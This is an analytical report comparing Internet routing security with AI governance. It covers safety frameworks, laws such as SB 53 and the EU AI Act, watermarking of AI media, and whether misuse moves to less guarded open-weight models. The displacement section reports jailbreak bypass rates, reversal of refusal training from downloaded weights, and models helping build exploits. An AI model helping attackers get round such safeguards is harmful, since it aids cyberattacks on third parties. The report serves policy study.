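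The companies' shared argument is strongest for preventing misuse and halting development, because a rival can supply what the careful company withholds. It is weak for publishing test results, paying for an independent audit or monitoring one's own agents. Those measures cost money but are useful even if no other company takes them, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to omit them.

### What the law adds

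Legislators built on policies that companies had already adopted. GovAI describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislation now also influences company policies. The Future of Life Institute links a round of fuller policies from five companies to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies most fully to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law, as quoted by METR, requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company defines its danger thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them.

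California's law requires a company to publish its testing procedures and follow them. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. The FCC's proposal for broadband providers, which has not taken effect, is similar. It would have made providers write plans for signing and filtering without requiring them to do either.

When the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company's promises become binding, but it also has a reason to promise less. Some companies keep what the law requires separate from their voluntary commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in separate documents. This separation may simply make the documents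 easier to read, but it may also mean that a regulator can enforce only the less ambitious one.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the code opened for signature in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

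Signatories of the safety chapter have to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. METR (2025) interprets the code as requiring a framework that covers both the assessment of risks and the measures against them. Signatories also commit to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, so the chapter requires testing and, in some cases, holding a model back, although the company decides what is acceptable. The chapter requires less publication than California does. A company has to show its framework to the EU's AI Office, but it need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. A signatory can therefore meet the code and still score poorly in an audit of public documents, which is a further reason to be cautious about Mistral's last place.

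As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute lists among state rules in force or on the way.

In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security under export-control rules. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's model Sol. These orders are the only measures described here in which someone other than the developer decided that a model should not be available. They covered particular models and created no general duty to test or publish, so a developer could not have prepared for them by improving its safety policy.

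## Labels for AI-made media: who attaches them and who checks them

A label that marks a picture as AI-made resembles a ROA more closely than a safety policy does, because software can check it without judgement. One company attaches the label when it generates the picture, and another has to read it and tell viewers. Neither company does its part reliably. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports machine-readable marks in the output of 19 of the 50 popular image generators tested. In October 2025, five large platforms labelled only about a third of the AI-made posts that a journalist uploaded.

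### A signed record inside the file

The best-known label is Content Credentials, a standard overseen by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021. It works like this:

1. The generator creates a picture and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. It writes a record containing the hash and the name of the program that made the picture, signs the record, and stores it in the file's metadata. A camera can do the same for a real photograph, and editing software can add entries for later changes.
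3. Anyone who receives the file can use free software to recompute the hash, verify the signature, and look up the signer on a list of trusted certificates.

If somebody alters the picture but leaves the record in place, the check detects the change. However, anyone can delete the record, which leaves an ordinary file. BGPsec's signatures can be removed in the same way, though no network along the path can remove a ROA, because it sits in a public repository and not in the announcement.

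Removing a video's credentials takes no skill. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which Sora's download button kept the credentials but the browser's "Save as" command dropped them. Social media platforms also often strip metadata from uploads, to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy.

### A mark in the picture itself

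An invisible watermark slightly changes the picture itself, so it survives when the metadata is lost. In a simple version, the generator picks 1,000 pixels by a secret rule and nudges the brightness of each to an odd or even number, following a secret pattern. In an unmarked picture, about 500 of the 1,000 would match the pattern by chance, and very rarely more than 550. If light editing scrambles many of the pixels and 700 still match, the picture was almost certainly marked.

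Practical systems use sturdier changes. Some alter the parts of the image data that compression works on, and others put a pattern in the random noise from which an image model starts. Google's SynthID is the most prominent of these watermarks. In July 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners on such tools.

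Only someone with the right detector can read an invisible watermark. When Sora launched, OpenAI kept its detector for internal use. OpenAI now has a public page that checks images and audio for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks, but it states that the page detects only content made with OpenAI's own tools. Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude* is a similar page for Claude. A person with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to try several companies' checkers, whereas a single RPKI validator can read the records of all five registries.

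C2PA also supports fingerprints, which are codes computed from the picture and kept in an outside database. Software can use one to find a record that somebody has stripped from the file. This makes the label more like a ROA, because the record no longer has to travel with the thing it describes.

### Which generators attach marks

Rijsbosch and colleagues made at least two pictures with each of the 50 systems. One prompt asked for a PhD student, and the other openly asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. The researchers then inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors, and searched each system's documentation and any public code.

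| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App that names the outside model it uses | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that doesn't name its model | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The totals overstate the protection. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their pictures, and six relied entirely on plain metadata, which anyone can edit. Only five used Content Credentials. Five of the nine systems with a visible label let users remove it by ticking a box or paying, and the other four (8% of those studied) offered no such option. However, the researchers may have missed watermarks that companies don't disclose, and they may have lost some metadata when a site had no download button.

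Apps built on an AI model often lack the marks that the model's developer uses. Most of the apps that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies use invisible watermarks in some of their models, but the researchers found no such watermarks in many of the apps. In 2025, the version of Sora for software developers also added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. A deployer that gets its classifiers from the developer may still have to add the marks itself.

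Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest building the watermark into the model, so that a deployer would have to remove it instead of adding it. That would make marking the default, and defaults have worked best at getting address holders to sign.

More recent checks of individual companies have had mixed results. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reports that Google was attaching C2PA data more consistently by March 2026. Meta didn't seem to attach any to pictures from its meta.ai service, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user tested Sora videos and found the data only in those downloaded without the visible watermark, although OpenAI had said that all Sora videos carried it.

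Membership of C2PA is therefore weak evidence that a company attaches marks, just as China Telecom's membership of MANRS was weak evidence that it signed its routes. The same applies to TikTok, which joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

### Which platforms check them

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube labelled the video, with the notice "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. TikTok and LinkedIn had both promised the year before to use the credentials to label AI-made video, but neither labelled this one. The test used only one video, so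 it can't show how often platforms fail.

Indicator ran a much larger test in October 2025, with 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

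Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the test posts, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Some of these failures began with the generator. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the news media standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. Everything they missed must therefore have come from Google's or Meta's tools, and Meta's files apparently had no credentials. A platform can't act on a mark that nobody attached, just as a route filter can't reject a hijack of an unsigned address block.

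Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data from marks only internally, without telling viewers. Still, outsiders can test for a visible label by uploading a marked file, which is far easier than finding out whether a network filters invalid routes.

Chatbots are not yet a good substitute for platform checks. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Google's Gemini recognised pictures from Google's own generator in all five tests, even with the watermarks removed, but did poorly on Sora videos.

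### Who pays and who gains

An address holder signs to protect traffic to its own network, whereas a company that marks AI-made pictures mostly helps strangers and may annoy customers who want pictures without any sign of AI. In the model by Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, customers' traffic rewards providers for adopting a security measure, but some small apps make money by selling subscriptions that remove the visible label.

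Large developers have their own reasons to attach hidden marks. Training on AI-made pictures can degrade a model, so developers benefit from recognising them, and many of these companies also run platforms they don't want flooded with fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues think such motives may explain why large companies do most of the marking. These motives don't require a label that viewers can see, which fits the finding that eight of the ten developers' own products had hidden marks and only two had visible ones.

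Publishers of genuine material have the strongest reason to sign it. In October 2026, Government Communications announced in *Content Credentials* that the British government was trying the technology on some of its own content. Like a holder of Internet addresses, the government is protecting its own name by signing.

A platform that keeps and displays marks has to change how it processes uploads, but the benefit goes to viewers and to people a fake might impersonate. Labels could also eventually become too numerous to be useful. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that Meta warned against "overwhelming people" with labels when it signed a European code on labelling. But Instagram missed 90 of 105 images in Indicator's test, so it is far from labelling too much.

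### What a missing label means

Suppose that 30 of every 100 pictures on a platform are AI-made. If generators mark 40% of those and the platform labels every marked one, 12 pictures get a label. Of the 88 unlabelled pictures, 18 are AI-made, or about 20%. If the platform reads only half of the marks, 24 of the 94 unlabelled pictures are AI-made, or about 26%. A viewer who sees no label therefore learns very little, since the chance was 30% to begin with. If 95% of AI-made pictures got a label, the chance that an unlabelled one was AI-made would fall to about 2%.

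Even these figures are too favourable for media made to deceive. Someone who intends to deceive can strip the mark or choose a generator that doesn't attach one, so harmful fakes are especially likely to be unlabelled.

An unlabelled picture is much like a route classed as "not found". Platforms accept unlabelled pictures because most real photographs have no credentials, and networks accept "not found" routes for much the same reason. The Post quotes the researcher Arosha Bandara as saying that if people stopped accepting unlabelled pictures, everyone might have to distrust all photographs and video until somebody proved them real.

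But once a holder signs a ROA for a block, any other network's announcement of that block becomes invalid, whereas Content Credentials describe only the file they are attached to. Even if a prime minister's office signs all its videos, a fake video of the prime minister doesn't become invalid and just has no record.

The office could get closer to the routing result by announcing that it signs everything, so that viewers distrust any unsigned video attributed to it. The announcement would serve as the trustworthy list of adopters that Ozment and Schechter's model requires. This would work only on platforms that preserve the credentials, because on others the office's genuine videos would also be unsigned.

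### Whom the law binds

The EU's AI Act requires labelling by companies that provide generative AI systems and by some of their users, but not by platforms as such. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes have had to label them visibly since August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

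The EU's AI Act doesn't require a private person who makes a deepfake and posts it for no commercial purpose to label it. According to the law firm William Fry, a platform that merely passes the deepfake on is also exempt, because the European Commission's guidelines don't count it as a user of the AI system. A draft of the guidelines only encouraged platforms to preserve marks, according to Covington, another law firm. The AI Act therefore requires the generator's provider to attach a mark but lets the platform remove it. The EU's Digital Services Act, however, separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks.

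Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's marking and labelling duties. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Its list doesn't include Midjourney, xAI or Stability AI, though the Act binds them too. Black Forest Labs may matter more than its size suggests because many apps use its models.

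California already regulates AI generators and was due to regulate platforms next. Since 2 August 2026, generators have had to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The law at first covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment of 30 September removed that threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

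Under an earlier amendment, described in Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025), large platforms must detect the data from 1 January 2027 and make it available to users, for example through a link. This addresses the half of the problem that the AI Act leaves out, and the two laws could reinforce each other. If a company marks its output everywhere because of the European rule, platforms in California will have more marks to read.

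Under the same amendment, and from the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't attach the required marks, according to Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*. Carriers and exchange points, by contrast, still accept unsigned routes. A model-hosting site can refuse an unmarked system without cutting anyone off from the network, but it may lose many of its models. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, eight of the ten systems on Hugging Face produced unmarked pictures.

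## Tests of whether less guarded AI models undo the protection of others

Someone who wants an unmarked fake can choose an image generator that doesn't attach marks, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can look for a model that will give it. This movement of misuse from a guarded system to a less guarded one is called displacement, and safeguards are less useful the more it happens. There is good evidence on how much safeguards differ and on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but very little on how often people switch to less guarded systems.

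Suppose that 1,000 people a year ask for the same dangerous help, spread evenly over ten equally capable models. Nine of the models refuse every such request and the tenth refuses none. If nobody switches, the safeguards stop 900 people. If everyone who meets a refusal moves to the tenth model, they stop nobody. If 40% give up because switching takes effort or skill, they stop 360. In general,

people stopped = requests × share refused × (1 − share of those refused who succeed elsewhere).

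In all three cases, nine out of ten models have the safeguard, so no one can work out from the adoption rate alone how much misuse the safeguard prevents.

If the unguarded model is three months behind the others, their safeguards delay access to each new dangerous ability by three months. When the leading models gain such an ability in January, a determined user has to wait until April to get help with it. But anything the leading models could do more than three months ago is available to everyone.

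### How much the safeguards differ

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests the safeguards of models from several countries. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI tested the model with two kinds of requests about hacking and got opposite results.

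The first test used 30 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In these tasks, the model works as an agent and tries to build a working attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose, which a sensible attacker would avoid doing.

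On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not correctness, so the result doesn't show how much the answers would help anyone.

CAISI tested the American models with the classifiers and other protections that the public encounters, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added protections. The comparison is fair for displacement because users who download a model get it in that state, but it may understate the protection on Z.ai's own website.

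Other tests mostly agree that open-weight models offer little resistance to cyber tasks:

- The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely impeded the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but not in a way that stopped the testers.
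- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models, so this test compares abilities and not refusals.

The sharpest contrast comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks and had an incentive to choose ones that Claude resists, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

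Common benchmarks can hide the difference. The cloud company Ubicloud compared three open-weight models with Claude and found that three of the four refused 96% to 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. That fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious questions. A buyer who looked only at HarmBench would conclude that most of these models are about equally safe.

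Open-weight models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In July 2026 the security company F5 scored models on resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.1, the Chinese model Qwen3.5 scored 81.1, and GLM-5.2 scored 46.6. CAISI, by contrast, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to such attacks than the other Chinese models it tested. The two tests used different attacks and mostly different comparison models, so a ranking from a single test is weak evidence.

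For displacement, though, the average open-weight model matters less than the least guarded one that can do the task. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model available, and if F5's score is right, it was also poorly protected. Strong safeguards on Qwen would not stop a user from downloading GLM-5.2 instead.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on a composite index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

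How far open-weight models lag behind the leaders depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If the next one came out after 120 days and was also 64 days behind, the lag would average about 124 days over that period, nearly twice the lag at release.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, puts the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months on this measure, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5)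 = 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

The lag looks longer on private tests, which developers can't see in advance. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI's results suggest something similar. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software test.

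In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, and almost 7 months behind on a simulated attack on a company network.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Composite score, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
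| Epoch AI | Composite score, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| LessWrong post | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Composite cyber score | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by AISI's measure the lag narrowed. Barry's later figure doesn't show that the lag widened again, because Epoch AI uses a different index.

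Measuring a model's lag in months can also hide a qualitative difference in what it can do. In the UK and US tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker who can make ten attempts may care more about that success than about the average. However, the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

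For many crimes, the lag behind closed models doesn't matter, because the crimes don't require the latest abilities. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. Although GLM-5.3 was months behind closed models at the time, it worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

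### Whether attackers actually switch

Developers can't easily count how many banned users move to other models, because they usually can't see what someone does after a ban. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it caught being used for cyber misuse. That total doesn't show how many of the users gave up, opened new accounts, or moved to another company's model or an open-weight one.

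Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail about a few cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which the company chose for being notable rather than typical. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude to automate much of its work, from phishing to rebuilding malware that security products had detected. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted and disrupted the operation, but it doesn't report whether the group moved to another model.

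Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse it found of its more capable Fable and Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation, or training another model on their answers. The company says that safeguards on the stronger models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. These safeguards may have displaced attackers to the company's less guarded models. Alternatively, fewer people may have had access to the strongest models, some of which Anthropic had restricted, or misuse of them may have gone undetected.

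Some attackers went to considerable trouble to use a guarded AI service. One criminal group stole AI access keys during its break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This may suggest that open-weight models are not a perfect substitute, but it doesn't prove that the attackers needed a better model, because a stolen key also gave them free computing power and an account in somebody else's name.

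Evidence from actual attacks is just as thin. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use freely available tools, but not that a guarded model had first refused their requests. An open-source agent can also be a program that sends prompts to a closed model, so the attack may not have used an open model at all. And a single case can't show how often attackers switch models.

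Price is unlikely to stop many attackers from switching models. AISI estimated that one long run of its network test cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers who switched would save money, although the cheapest model was also less capable.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so most users have to rent servers or use a company that hosts it. A host can monitor its customers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. An attacker who runs a model at home to avoid monitoring is therefore further behind than the lag of the best open-weight model suggests.

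### Protection that stays with the model

Some safeguards are not included in a model's downloadable weights. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch of GLM-5.3, that it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems run alongside the model on the host's computers and, like a provider's route filter, protect only what passes through them. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these systems, leaving only the training.

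Training a model to refuse harmful requests is weak protection against a skilled user. AISI says that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse this training. CAISI left it intact in every model it tested, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the models are to misuse. A skilled user also has to remove a safeguard only once, because anyone can then share the altered copy, and an unskilled user needs only to find it.

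Filtering the training data should in principle last longer than refusal training, which teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but does not remove it. A developer who filters removes material on, say, dangerous viruses before training begins, so the model never learns it. Somebody could still train the model on the missing material, but would have to find it, know which parts were important, and pay for the extra training. A user could also give the model the relevant documents to read. Filtering is therefore most promising where the dangerous knowledge is hard to find and can be separated from useful knowledge.

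Filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because much of what a model needs to attack software is also what it needs to repair it. CAISI had to give its test requests an openly malicious purpose because so many cyber tasks have legitimate uses. A developer who filtered out everything useful to attackers would probably end up with a worse programming assistant. None of the comparative tests described above examined filtered models, so they did not measure how long such protection lasts. AISI says that several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

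An open-weight developer can also delay public release. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners two weeks before releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building attacks. Two weeks is enough to fix a few serious flaws, but it is much shorter than the months that defenders had with the closed models.

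### Whether the weakest safeguard sets the level of risk

On one view, the least guarded capable model determines what criminals can do, and safeguards on other models mostly inconvenience honest users. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applied this view to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to trusted defenders since April because it was so good at building attacks. Uren wrote in June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned about AI, and took the agencies to no longer believe that anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users. Google uses similar logic in its rule that it may consider other public models when judging the risk of its own.

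Uren was somewhat early, because restricting Mythos Preview still kept a real ability out of general use. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model that month, scored 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. By September, however, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, could also build complete attacks by itself.

The opposing view is that the months in between were valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during its restricted release. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

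The value of that time depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders can fix 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model at once, all 1,000 flaws are open to them. If they get it three months later, 700 are left, and after six months, 400. If defenders find the flaws but don't fix them, the delay gains them almost nothing. The Firefox experiment complicates this, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users have installed the update.

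Restricting access to AI models also hinders defence. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control those tools. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers. A volunteer who maintains an important program but doesn't qualify for a restricted model benefits little when other defenders get early access to it.

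Detection has value even when an attacker could have switched to another model. Anthropic could identify the Russian group's targets and pass on what it knew because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no AI company would have had records of its activity. A refusal can therefore backfire if it drives an attacker to a private model, since investigators may lose sight of the whole operation while the attacker gives up only a little ability. For skilled attackers, quiet monitoring followed by a ban may achieve more than an immediate refusal, provided the company acts before the damage is done.

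Each view fits some kinds of misuse better than others. When open-weight models already do a task well, such as exploiting a software flaw whose fix is public, a refusal by Claude or ChatGPT mainly stops people who can't or won't use another model. When only the newest closed models have an ability, safeguards still withhold it from attackers until open-weight models catch up, which recent estimates suggest takes roughly three to seven months. Biology is harder to classify because CAISI's results show that GLM-5.2 answers more of the sensitive questions, but they don't show whether its answers would work.

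## What the routing record predicts for AI, and where the comparison fails

People who want to misuse AI can switch to a less guarded model, and routing has no exact counterpart to that. The comparison is still useful if it leads to predictions that could prove wrong. The routing record suggests five, and the evidence on AI so far supports some much better than others.

### Earlier comparisons with Internet security

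Writers on AI governance have drawn mostly on Internet security's standards and design mistakes, and hardly at all on measurements of adoption. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) cited cybersecurity as a field where standards had spread good practice worldwide. Treaties, national rules, government purchasing and market pressure can all help a standard spread. But Cihon thought market pressure would do little to spread standards for fundamental research and other practices remote from any sale. For example, a bank can compare how two chatbots treat its customers' data, but it doesn't see how their developers guard a half-trained model. Routing security has the same problem. Clark, Testart and colleagues note in *A path forward* that it is complex and expensive for Internet providers and gives them little competitive advantage.

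Three works on AI discuss routing directly. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) use BGP as an example of security added to a finished design. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests is similar, because it comes after the model has learned almost everything else and leaves gaps. The model may refuse a request in English but answer it when it is written in another language or a simple code. Their argument is about how well such measures work, not who adopts them.

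Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use BGP to warn about lock-in. A network that leaves a common protocol may lose traffic, and it benefits from leaving only once enough others have left too. The closest comparison to the present one is in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, where Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) list the RPKI with three other Internet security and addressing upgrades that spread slowly although the technology worked. They expect the same trouble for the protocols that connect AI agents to outside tools. None of the three works compares signing with filtering, and most of the predictions below depend on that distinction.

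Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that Internet-style governance may suit AI that poses minimal risks, but prefers something like the international controls on nuclear technology for AI that could do broad harm and needs large, traceable resources. This is a good reason not to copy the Internet's voluntary arrangements. It is a weaker objection to learning from them, because AI safety measures are largely voluntary today, whether or not they should be.

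Every analogy is open to this kind of criticism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology, and found that critics of the analogy often point to differences between the two fields. LawAI's *AI is Like…* warns that people often use an analogy without noticing. Stating in advance what would refute each prediction partly protects against that.

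### Prediction 1: publishing claims spreads faster than checking and refusing

By July 2026, address holders had signed about two thirds of announced prefixes, while the highest estimate of filtering was only about a quarter. The gap already existed in 2017, when *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation* described the RPKI as fairly well filled with ROAs but filtering as "negligible, according to operator gossip".

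AI looks similar so far. Twelve of the 20 companies that promised a frontier safety policy had published one by the end of 2025, but none of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's audit had run a controlled trial of how much its main model would help people do serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their policies, and that no standardised external audit exists.

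California's laws are following the same order. Large developers have had to publish a framework since January 2026, but the state's registry of certified independent auditors doesn't have to be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that companies are meant to disclose their evidence and government bodies are meant to verify it, but conclude that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

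Companies can also weaken a claim after publishing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Eight of the revisions came with the company's own account of what had changed, and someone who read only that account would not have learned of 64% of the material changes. If a vague mention of the general topic counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from its definition of dangerously accelerated AI research, but announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

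Zhu and several language models did all the coding, and they often disagreed about what counts as a partial mention, so the 64% is less certain than the direction of the changes. When a holder loosens a ROA, anyone's software can detect it at the next download, whereas somebody has to read both versions of a company's safety policy to see that it was loosened.

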